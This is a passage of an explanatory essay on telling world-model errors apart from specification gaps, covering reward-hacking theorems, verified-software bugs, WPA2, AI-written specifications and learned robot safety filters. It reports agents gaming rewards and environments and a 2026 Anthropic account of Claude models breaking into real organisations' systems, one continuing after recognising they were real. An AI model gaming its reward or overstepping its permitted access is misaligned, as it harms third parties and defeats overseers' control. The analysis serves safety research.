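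The simulator must also give some probability to every step that can really happen. The water plant's model breaks this condition because it gives contamination zero probability. The correction would apply only to surges that cause no contamination, with a penalty of about 0.1 each, so surging would still look better than normal dosing.

### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

The cleaning robot's second reward function, which counts the attic and the bedroom, was safe because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and scores 1. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time is worth only 1.5 to the owner but scores 1.5, so the worse policy now gets the higher score.

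Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are hackable on any set of policies containing an *open subset*, unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. An open subset is a group of policies in which any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities produces another policy in the group.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result for world models. The earlier proof doesn't apply directly because it depends on value being a weighted sum of rewards. Transition probabilities affect value in a more complicated way, because they change how often the policy reaches every later state.

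The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the open subset, the same changes are improvements under both models throughout it. The paper proves that the two models must then rank all the policies alike. The argument also works for reward functions, so the earlier theorem is a special case.

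A shorter argument covers policies that can change over time. If two models never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they must agree on a best and a worst policy. A weighted coin flipped at the start can choose between those two. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 70% chance of the best policy under one model, but only as good as a 50% chance under the other. A 60% chance is then worse than the third policy under the first model and better under the second, so the models rank that pair in opposite orders. To rule this out, every policy must be as good as the same chance under both models, which makes their rankings identical.

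Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't rule out reversals. The theorem still applies to policies within any fixed margin of the best value, and to policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will be hackable relative to people's broader values. They suggest limiting the available policies or how hard the system optimises, or not relying on reward functions at all.

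### How strong is the link from exploitation to hacking?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of reward functions. The proof takes two policies, π and π′, that the models rank in opposite orders, with π better under the first model. It then defines a new reward for each state and action, equal to how much more often π′ visits that pair than π does under the first model. This new reward function ranks π′ above π, reversing the original reward function's ranking.

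But the construction never uses the second model. It requires only that the two policies differ in value under the first model, and multiplying the original reward function by −1 would work just as well. The result therefore shows only that if two policies differ in value, some reward function reverses their ranking, which is true even if nobody has a faulty world model.

A stronger link holds when a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies. Some reward function then gives each policy the same real-world value that the wrong model gives it. At the water plant, a bonus of 0.9 per surge does this for never surging and always surging. With three policies, such a reward function may not exist, as adding the policy of surging on half the days shows.

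The paper uses an example with two actions to show that reward hacking doesn't always imply model exploitation. One reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the first action, and the other gives 1 whenever it takes the second. One policy always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, so the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders. But changing the world model can't reverse either ranking, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state.

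This example works only for policies that ignore the state. Suppose one policy takes the first action in warm weather and the second in cold weather, while another does the opposite. If only the first action earns a reward, the first policy scores higher under a model that predicts mostly warm weather, and the second policy scores higher under a model that predicts mostly cold weather, so these models are exploitable.

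### Small sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues reach a more hopeful result when the number of policies is finite. Every reward function then has at least one proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or valuing all of them equally. The proof gradually changes the original reward function toward one that reverses some pair. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward function at the first tie treats them as equal without reversing any pair.

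*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. The three dosing policies are an example, because surging on half the days is equivalent to a weighted mixture of the other two. A reward function can only rank them from most to least surging, rank them from least to most, or value all three equally.

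Even the corrected theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and a designer may not have chosen it. For example, the cleaning robot has just eight deterministic policies, but a proxy that rewards it only for cleaning the attic is hackable.

For world models, the paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a safe approximation that ranks policies differently, meaning one that does so without reversing the order of any two. In its example, an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, and the right action in each state earns 1. One policy always takes the right action, another does so in only one of the states, and a third never does. Every possible world model ranks the policies in that order, so no such approximation exists.

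In the paper's example, a planner can't exploit any model, however inaccurate. The example shows that a guarantee for rewards doesn't carry over to models, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that exploitation persists in finite sets of policies. Exploitation is possible in other small sets, since the faulty dilution model reverses the ranking of never surging and always surging. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a safe approximation.

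### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

The original definition counts even a tiny reversal, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε.

The limit on planning comes from the *simulation lemma*, a 2002 result about how much a policy's value can differ between two models. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With γ = 0.9, it is 10. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward function is wrong by at most e anywhere, and the model never places more than a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The original lemma limits the error in value to

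e × h + γ × δ × h²

The effect of reward error grows in proportion to the horizon, but the effect of model error grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason researchers such as Janner predict only a few steps ahead. But specification gaps aren't necessarily less serious, because a reward function that ignores a poison can be completely wrong whenever the poison is present. In that case e is 1, and the lemma gives no useful bound at any horizon.

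Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original limit is much too high for long horizons. It lets the model misplace another share δ of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. With δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000, it allows an error of nearly 10,000, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two models' predictions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, the same form as the guaranteed-safe formula. If the reward function is correct, the largest possible error in value is

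B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

which is about 909 in this case. The *safe horizon* is the longest effective horizon for which B is no greater than ε:

H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With a model error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. If the water plant made one dosing decision an hour, the horizon would grow from 11 hours to about four days.

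The tolerance doesn't limit how much the planner can lose. Suppose dosing method X earns 1 per step and method Y earns 0.92, with an effective horizon of 11. The model predicts a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at each step for X and none for Y, but the reverse is true. The model values X at 10 and Y at 10.12, so the planner picks Y. The real values are 11 for X and 9.2 for Y, so the planner loses 1.8. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the model's value for Y is only 0.12 higher than its value for X. Lobel and Parr show that the planner's loss can be up to twice B, or 2 in this case.

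The safe horizon can also be much too cautious. The paper gives two examples of exploitable models with an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversals had margins of 0.66 and 4.35, but the formula could rule out only margins above 8.79 and 8.52. Developers may also struggle to find δ, because it is the largest error over all states and actions. A single badly modelled action is enough to make it large.

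### From rankings to safety checks

Model error can be rewritten this way for infinite sets of states too, but the theorems about reversals and the safe horizon assume finite numbers of states and actions. The reversal theorems show only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will find it. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts policies that score badly but have excellent real results, which a planner is unlikely to discover. For example, they point out that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't also solve climate change.

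*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the one that a learned reward function rates best and a reference policy. A reversal would then mean that optimising the learned reward had produced worse real results than the reference policy. For world models, the evidence that planners find reversals comes from experiments such as those of Tian and colleagues, not from the theorems.

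A safety check approves or rejects plans instead of ranking them. Suppose it requires at least a 99% predicted chance of meeting the safety rule. If the model gives two plans chances of 99.9% and 99.8%, and the real chances are the other way round, the model is exploitable but both plans meet the requirement. If the model instead gives them 99.5% and 99.4%, and the real chances are 60% and 50%, it ranks them correctly but the check approves two dangerous plans. A world model can therefore be unexploitable by the paper's definition and still be unsafe to use in a safety check.

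A rule that judges only outcomes can't always imitate a model error either. Plan B passes because the faulty model predicts that the chlorine surge will be diluted. To approve plan B with the true model, the rule would have to accept excess chlorine at the tap. But an ordinary overdose can lead to the same outcome, and the original check rejects the overdose because the faulty model predicts its result correctly. To accept that outcome for plan B and reject it for the overdose, a rule must also consider which plan caused it. The altered reward function avoids this problem because it scores actions as well as states.

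## Can the two failures be told apart when people wrote both the model and the specification?

If investigators see only what a planner chose, they may be able to explain the choice by either a false forecast or an odd reward. If they also have the written model and rule, they can compare the model with the world, and the rule with what its designers wanted. This works only if people agree on which world the model was meant to describe.

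### Simulator bugs

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders built forts, and the seekers learned to reach them by standing on a box and riding it. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground.

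If the simulated game is all that matters, the simulator is the world, so M and M* are the same and riding a box really does get a seeker into the fort. The designers wanted strategies that a person might try, but their reward for finding hiders didn't exclude this one, so it is specification exploitation. If the agents are instead prototypes for real robots, the plan would fail, because a real robot can't ride a box with nothing to push against. The same behaviour, from the same code and agents, is then model exploitation.

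Likewise, the vanishing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom count as model exploitation only because the researchers wanted a policy for the real game.

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well by following the scoring rules in a way that misses their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds glitches or omissions in its environment. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the limits of the environment jointly define the task.

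One example from Dharna and colleagues comes from simulated battles in StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Dharna and colleagues list the case under environments because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI couldn't step in. They add that it would have gone under rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents instead.

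Classifying a failure by how it was fixed makes the category depend on which fix the engineers found convenient. In the hide-and-seek work, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it across an endless floor. The researchers fixed this single exploit in both ways, changing the environment by adding boundaries to the floor and changing the reward by adding a penalty for going outside them. The substitution test gives the same result for the StarCraft case whichever fix the engineers choose. The engineers trained and judged the agents in the same game, so no forecast was false. The reward was at fault because it counted victories won by the built-in AI.

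The two ways of sorting can also disagree. Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues list this case under environments, but the search tested its circuits on physical hardware, so there was no simulator to exploit. It is specification exploitation, because the score rewarded any signal that looked stable for two milliseconds. The designers probably hadn't expected useful radio signals in the laboratory when they wrote the score, but a designer's false belief isn't part of M unless the planner or the verifier uses it to make predictions.

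### Bugs in verified software

Formally verified software is easier to investigate because its developers write down their assumptions. They prove that a program has certain properties if its surroundings, such as the network and the disk, behave as assumed. Verification engineers often use "specification" for the properties and the assumptions together, but here the assumptions belong to M and the required properties to S.

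Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that each keep copies of data on several servers and have a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with a tool that imitates awkward but permitted events, such as a duplicated message or an interrupted disk write, and checking whether bugs found in one system occurred in the others.

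| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when only part of one did |
| Specification | 2 | The required properties allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proof program had crashed |

One passage in the paper mentions four bugs in verification tools, but its list contains three, which fits the total of 16.

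Many of the 11 bugs in the first row involve a gap in the specification as well as a model error. Five could make a system return incorrect results, while the other six mostly made servers crash or stop responding. All 11 were in Verdi and Chapar, whose developers hadn't tried to prove that the servers would keep responding. A crashed server gives no wrong answers, so those six bugs could have remained even if the proofs had used perfect assumptions. To block them, the developers would have needed both accurate assumptions and a rule that servers must respond, as with plan D at the water plant.

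Written assumptions also let engineers repair a model error by changing the world to fit the model. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request. The developers answered that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as assumed. Their suggested fixes included sending the updates by another method, so that the assumption would hold, and modelling the network more accurately. The water plant's engineers could similarly install a mixing tank that actually dilutes plan B's chlorine surge.

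The specification bug in IronFleet led to a dispute about what the specification should have required. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the server's protection against repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that their specification didn't require the protection, but said that they knew this and didn't regard it as a bug. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

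The study covers only three systems. It focused on the code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere. The proofs do seem to have worked where they applied. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified communication protocols, whereas users of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2, a widely used Wi-Fi security standard, is harder to classify. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to work out a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally analysed this exchange, called the four-way handshake. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the paper proved that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers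 with the messages. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure as long as it never repeats a *nonce*, a number meant to be used only once with each key.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the nonces, so the device repeated some of them and the attacker could read private messages. But the key itself stayed secret, and the attacker couldn't impersonate either side during the handshake, so the properties proved in 2005 still held. The proof didn't cover when a device should install its key.

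Someone reviewing the handshake proof alone would call this a missing property. The key stayed secret, as the proof required, but messages that users wanted kept private were exposed. That makes the failure a specification gap, which the designers could close by requiring each device to install a key only once.

Someone reviewing the claim that Wi-Fi messages are private would call the failure a model error. That claim depends on both the handshake proof and the encryption proofs, and the encryption proofs assume that nonces never repeat, but on real devices they did. On this view, the specification required the right property, but the model left out a step that affected it.

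Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different claims. The repairs are also connected, since nobody can write a rule about installing keys if the model has no such step, just as nobody can judge a poison if the forecast contains only chlorine.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model of the standard detailed enough to show the attacks. The model separates working out a key from installing it, and it lets an attacker exploit repeated nonces. Without countermeasures, it reproduces the attacks. With certain countermeasures, Cremers and colleagues proved that the standard meets its security claims. Earlier countermeasures, supported only by informal arguments, had failed in 2018. This history favours calling the case a model omission, because a more detailed model let a verifier find the flaw.

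### Formal specifications written by AI

Formal specifications take a lot of work to write, so researchers are trying to get language models to write them. People can still read the result and look for both kinds of fault.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of both failures. A short piece of code swaps capital and small letters and leaves every other character alone. Its AI-written specification has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs that the proof covers, and a *postcondition*, which limits the results. The code passes verification. But when the input is a small letter, the postcondition only requires the output to be a capital letter, so code that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. This is a gap in S. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the code is supposed to handle, so the proof doesn't apply to them. This works like a false assumption in M, because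 real users will type those characters. The repairs also differ, since the postcondition has to become stricter and the precondition looser.

A successful proof can't reveal an error in the model or a gap in the specification. Even so, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most existing work judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. A specification that allowed every result would always pass that test. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes a nearly empty check of this kind, which both correct and faulty programs pass because it only requires a list's length to be at least zero.

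*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) suggests that programs can pass verification far more often than they pass a stricter check. In its tests of AI-generated programs for simple coding tasks, between 92% and 99% succeeded at Level 1, but only 1.9% to 2.7% succeeded at Level 3, the stricter check. A program that fails the stricter check isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures don't measure how many programs contain bugs.

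An AI-written specification can also copy a program's mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote specifications for faulty programs. Most of the specifications failed in some other way, but some would have let a verifier accept the faulty program. In over half of those cases (82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5), the faulty code had misled the language model. In the rest, the specification was just too weak. Copied mistakes are harder to diagnose because the program and its specification agree, so an investigator can find the error only by checking them against the original requirement.

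Tests can expose some of these gaps before anyone uses the program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds statements that should be false and prompts the language model again if the verifier accepts one. In several attempts, the code passed verification but the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. When the researchers compared the specifications for 110 programs with experts' versions, four had a postcondition that was too strong or a precondition that was too weak.

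Fonseca and colleagues suggest damaging the program instead and checking whether it still passes verification. Their tool makes random changes to the code. It needed an average of 18 attempts in one part of IronFleet, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third to find a change that removed the protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. The method doesn't require knowing about the gap beforehand, but a person has to decide whether the damaged program is worse.

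### Three incidents in 2026

Written instructions can give an AI agent a false description of its surroundings and an incomplete rule at the same time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

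In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first.

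The three models responded differently when signs appeared that the systems were real:

- **Mythos 5** reasoned that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the malicious software that it published. Its standard seems to have been adequate, and its picture of the surroundings was false.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. An accurate picture was enough to stop it, but only after it had done damage.
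- **Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7's mistake has features of both failures. Whether the testers had included a real company is a question about the world, so a wrong answer could count as an error in M. But it is also a question about what the rules permit, and a clear limit in the prompt would have answered it. Anthropic thinks such a limit would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

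Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it says they weren't operational issues alone. It lists protections it should have had, including explicit boundaries in the prompt and checks that a test environment is really sealed. Explicit boundaries complete the safety specification, while sealing the environment makes the prompt's description of it true.

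This is Anthropic's account of its own models, although the company says it is arranging for METR to review the incidents independently. Anthropic also warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions. In two of the incidents, the model turned to real targets after it had trouble reaching the fictional one, so searching for another route to the goal played a part. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

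### Diagnosing a failure afterwards

Engineers can make a failure easier to diagnose by keeping a record of every approved plan, including the model's full prediction, the rule in force and the proof. If a plan then does harm, they can investigate in three steps:

1. Run the proof again with a separate checker, to rule out a fault such as the crashed proof program.
2. Compare the recorded prediction with the real outcome, and apply the written rule to the real outcome. If the rule rejects it, a false prediction hid the violation.
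3. Show the recorded prediction to people who don't know what happened, and ask whether they would accept that outcome. If they wouldn't, the rule allowed something it should have prohibited.

In the last two steps, the engineers carry out the substitution test with measurements in place of M* and human judgement in place of S*. They need both steps because finding one fault doesn't rule out the other. If they find no fault in either step, the harm probably needed both errors, as it did in plan D.

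The engineers should decide in advance which world the model represents and which claim they are checking. Otherwise, they could argue about the result, as people can over the hide-and-seek agents and WPA2. They also need sensors that measure more than the quantities in the written rule.

If the prediction leaves out something the reviewers care about, they should be able to answer "can't tell". How the engineers present the prediction also matters. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people's judgements of video clips. It placed itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers had to add visual cues to help people judge depth.

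If the model predicts probabilities, the engineers may be unable to diagnose a single accident, because a plan can go wrong even if its predicted risk of 1% was right. They would have to look at many plans together. Among 1,000 independent plans with a predicted risk of 1% each, about ten accidents would be normal, but 30 would be strong evidence that the model underestimates the risk. Even then, the engineers couldn't tell which of the 30 accidents were due to the error.

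## What happens when the world model and the specification are learned from the same data?

Engineers can diagnose a failure if they can read both the prediction and the rule, but in many new robots they can read neither. Developers train one neural network to predict the results of actions and another to recognise danger, often on the same recordings. The prediction is a long list of unnamed numbers, and the rule is a network that turns those numbers into a score.

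Such a robot can still cause harm through a wrong prediction or a wrong rule. It can also cause harm because the numbers leave out a fact that the prediction and the rule both need.

### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses dangers that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations. In its main example, a robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles. A person can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled, but can't write down exactly how they will move inside the soft bag.

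Their *latent safety filter* has four learned parts:

- The *encoder* turns camera images and readings from the robot's own joints into a *latent state*, z, which is a compressed internal description of the situation.
- The *latent dynamics* predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- The *failure classifier* gives each latent state a score, ℓ(z), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. It learns from labelled images of safe and unsafe situations.
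- The *safety value*, V(z), estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can.

The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. For example, suppose the current state scores 0.8 and the robot has three possible actions, leading to states with values of −0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. The best action leads to 0.6, so the current state's value is 0.6. If all three actions led to negative values, the current state's value would be negative too, however safe the robot looked at that moment. In one simulated test, a robot knocked two blocks, which then toppled over. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

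A learning algorithm computes V from futures simulated by the latent dynamics, which researchers call the model's *imagination*. The robot therefore doesn't have to cause more accidents while it learns V. In use, the filter predicts the next latent state for each action the planner proposes. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy picks the action with the highest safety value.

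In the terms used so far, the encoder and the latent dynamics make up the world model, and the failure classifier is the safety specification. The safety value serves as the verifier, but it is a learned estimate, not a proof. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value would assure safety only in the robot's representation of the world.

The method worked fairly well in tests. In a simulated driving task with a known exact solution, the filter kept a car clear of an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points. A filter with access to the car's true position and the true rule managed 246. In a simulated task with 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which the robot toppled a block from 36% to 20%. With the real bag, it cut the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6% when applied to a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end.

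The backup policy creates a new risk because it, like the planner, can exploit errors. It searches for the action with the highest safety value, so it tends to find states whose danger the learned dynamics model or the classifier underestimates.

### A false escape

Errors in the latent dynamics can make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a position as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

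The opposite error is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training recordings never show the car driving into the rectangle. When the learned dynamics simulate this, the car jumps to a safe place outside it, and the safety value then treats driving in as harmless. With correct dynamics, the filter would have blocked the action using the same classifier, so this is ordinary model exploitation.

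The jump is hard to detect from the predicted state because the car ends up somewhere ordinary. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recordings that never entered the dangerous area. A filter based only on how familiar the predicted state looked detected 56% of the unsafe states, while one based on the state and the action together detected 87%.

Their own method recognised 95%. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, u. It then replaces the classifier's score with

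min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold that familiar actions rarely exceed. The new score is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε.

Seo and colleagues then tried a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

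| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the uncertainty term | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With a cruder uncertainty term | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty term cut failures by a third, but the filter intervened about five times as often. The cruder term, which also included randomness that more data wouldn't remove, prevented slightly more failures but left far more attempts unfinished.

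This method handles an error in the world model by rewriting the specification. The simulated car can still jump out of the rectangle, but the jump is a failure under the new rule. MOPO's reward penalty worked similarly.

The amended rule now forbids safe but unfamiliar actions as well as those people consider harmful. An engineer who compared it with the intended standard would find many false alarms and might loosen the rule, without realising that the false alarms were compensating for errors in the learned dynamics. It is also harder to say which part failed if a dangerous action passes because the networks happen to agree, since the dynamics made a false prediction and the rule was supposed to catch it.

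### When every network makes the same mistake

Networks trained on the same recordings can agree and still be wrong, as reward-model ensembles often do. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between the networks hardly changed when the car reached the patch, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

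Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state the dynamics model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new camera image. Recent differences set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. The filter therefore plans for the worst case over a set of predicted states, and the set grows when recent predictions have been wrong. On the slippery patch, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car clear.

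Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in all. In one condition, the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, and Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best. They also introduced similar mismatches in a simulated task where the arm had to avoid knocking over a vase. In that task, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, although the arm often stalled before finishing.

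The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings for the real arm, which makes 15 decisions a second, the theorem gives at least a 75% probability that the error will exceed the radius in no more than about 56% of the steps over ten seconds. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter changes what the robot does. The filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it may be too late if the first error causes the accident.

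### A wrong label

The failure classifier can be wrong even if the prediction is right. Suppose the dynamics model correctly predicts that one Skittle will land on the table, but the labelled images of failures all showed large spills, so the classifier scores that state as safe. Nakamura and colleagues counted even one fallen Skittle as a violation. Their intended standard would block the action but the learned classifier allows it, so this is a specification gap.

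The gap in the specification may be in the labels. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained filters for a simulated ball that must not touch a wall or a block. Each action pushes the ball five times, and the ball can then brake. Their training labels counted collisions during braking but not during the pushes, while their evaluation labels counted both. A filter could match the training labels perfectly and still allow collisions during the pushes, and evaluating it on those same labels would not have revealed them.

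A specification can also be a picture of what the robot must avoid. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies an image, and the filter treats any latent state similar enough to it as a failure. This lets people change the rule without retraining the world model. But similarity between raw latent states often matched people's idea of similarity poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network to bring the two closer together.

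Learning both parts from the same recordings probably makes their errors coincide. Suppose the dynamics mispredict 10% of dangerous situations and the classifier mislabels 10%. If the errors are independent, both parts are wrong about 1% of dangerous situations. If the errors occur because the same accidents are missing from the recordings, both parts could be wrong about the same 10%. More failures would then resemble plan D at the water plant, which still passed when the engineers repaired only the model or only the rule.

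### When two situations share a latent state

The encoder can cause a different kind of failure by giving a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof that no filter that relies on that state can be right about both. E(x) denotes the latent state the encoder computes in situation x, and r(z, a) denotes the filter's decision about action a in latent state z.

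1. Suppose E(x) = E(x′), but action a is safe in situation x and causes a crash in situation x′.
2. The filter's decision depends only on the latent state and the action, so r(E(x), a) = r(E(x′), a).
3. The right decisions are different, so the filter is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

The proof covers failure classifiers, safety values and uncertainty checks, as long as they read only the latent state and the action. Improving the classifier or giving it more labelled data doesn't help. Mootz and colleagues report that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy showed in 2025 that latent safety filters fail when the latent state lacks information relevant to safety.

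An encoder can lose this information without doing badly in training, because developers usually train it so that the dynamics can predict the next latent state. If the encoder leaves out a motionless block, the dynamics have one thing fewer to predict. Mootz and colleagues also distinguish facts the encoder drops from facts that were never in the observations. A second encoder can recover dropped facts from the same images, but if two bags of sweets look identical from every camera, only another sensor could tell them apart.

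This failure doesn't fit either category. Suppose the ball is about to hit a block that the latent state leaves out. The predicted latent state may exactly match the one the encoder will compute from the next image, so correcting the latent dynamics changes nothing. Replacing the classifier with the intended standard doesn't help either, because people would have to judge a latent state that represents both a safe ball and one about to crash, and neither label would be right for both.

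The failure is hard to classify as either a specification gap or a model error. The filter accepts an outcome that people condemn, which suggests a specification gap. Engineers can normally close such a gap by tightening the rule, but here a tighter rule would also reject the safe situation. The latent state also leaves out the block, which could count as a model error. However, it may leave out the colour of the walls too, and nobody would call that an error. Leaving out the block is a fault only because the safety rule depends on the block's position.

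The fault is in the representation that the model and the rule share, so it is harder to repair than in plan D, where the engineers could correct the model and the rule separately. If the engineers replace the shared encoder, the numbers in the latent state change meaning, so they also have to retrain the dynamics, the classifier and the safety value.

Monitoring gives little warning. Cao and Bansal's filter compares two latent states, and if neither represents the block, they may not differ until the ball hits the block.

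### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues tested whether different training methods avoid the problem. The ball moves through a U-shaped maze, and a block sits in a random position. The cameras show the block, but the ball's own position and speed reveal nothing about it. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and used the labels in three ways:

- They trained a world model without the labels, then trained a classifier on its latent states.
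- They added the labels to the world model's own training, so that the encoder had a reason to keep facts relevant to safety.
- They left the first world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder for the filter, using only the labels.

To compare the filters fairly, they gave each one a threshold that should let through at most 2% of dangerous actions. They scored 598 dangerous actions that they hadn't used for training and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

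| Labels used to train | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 0% | 39% |
| The world model itself | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 10% | 32% |
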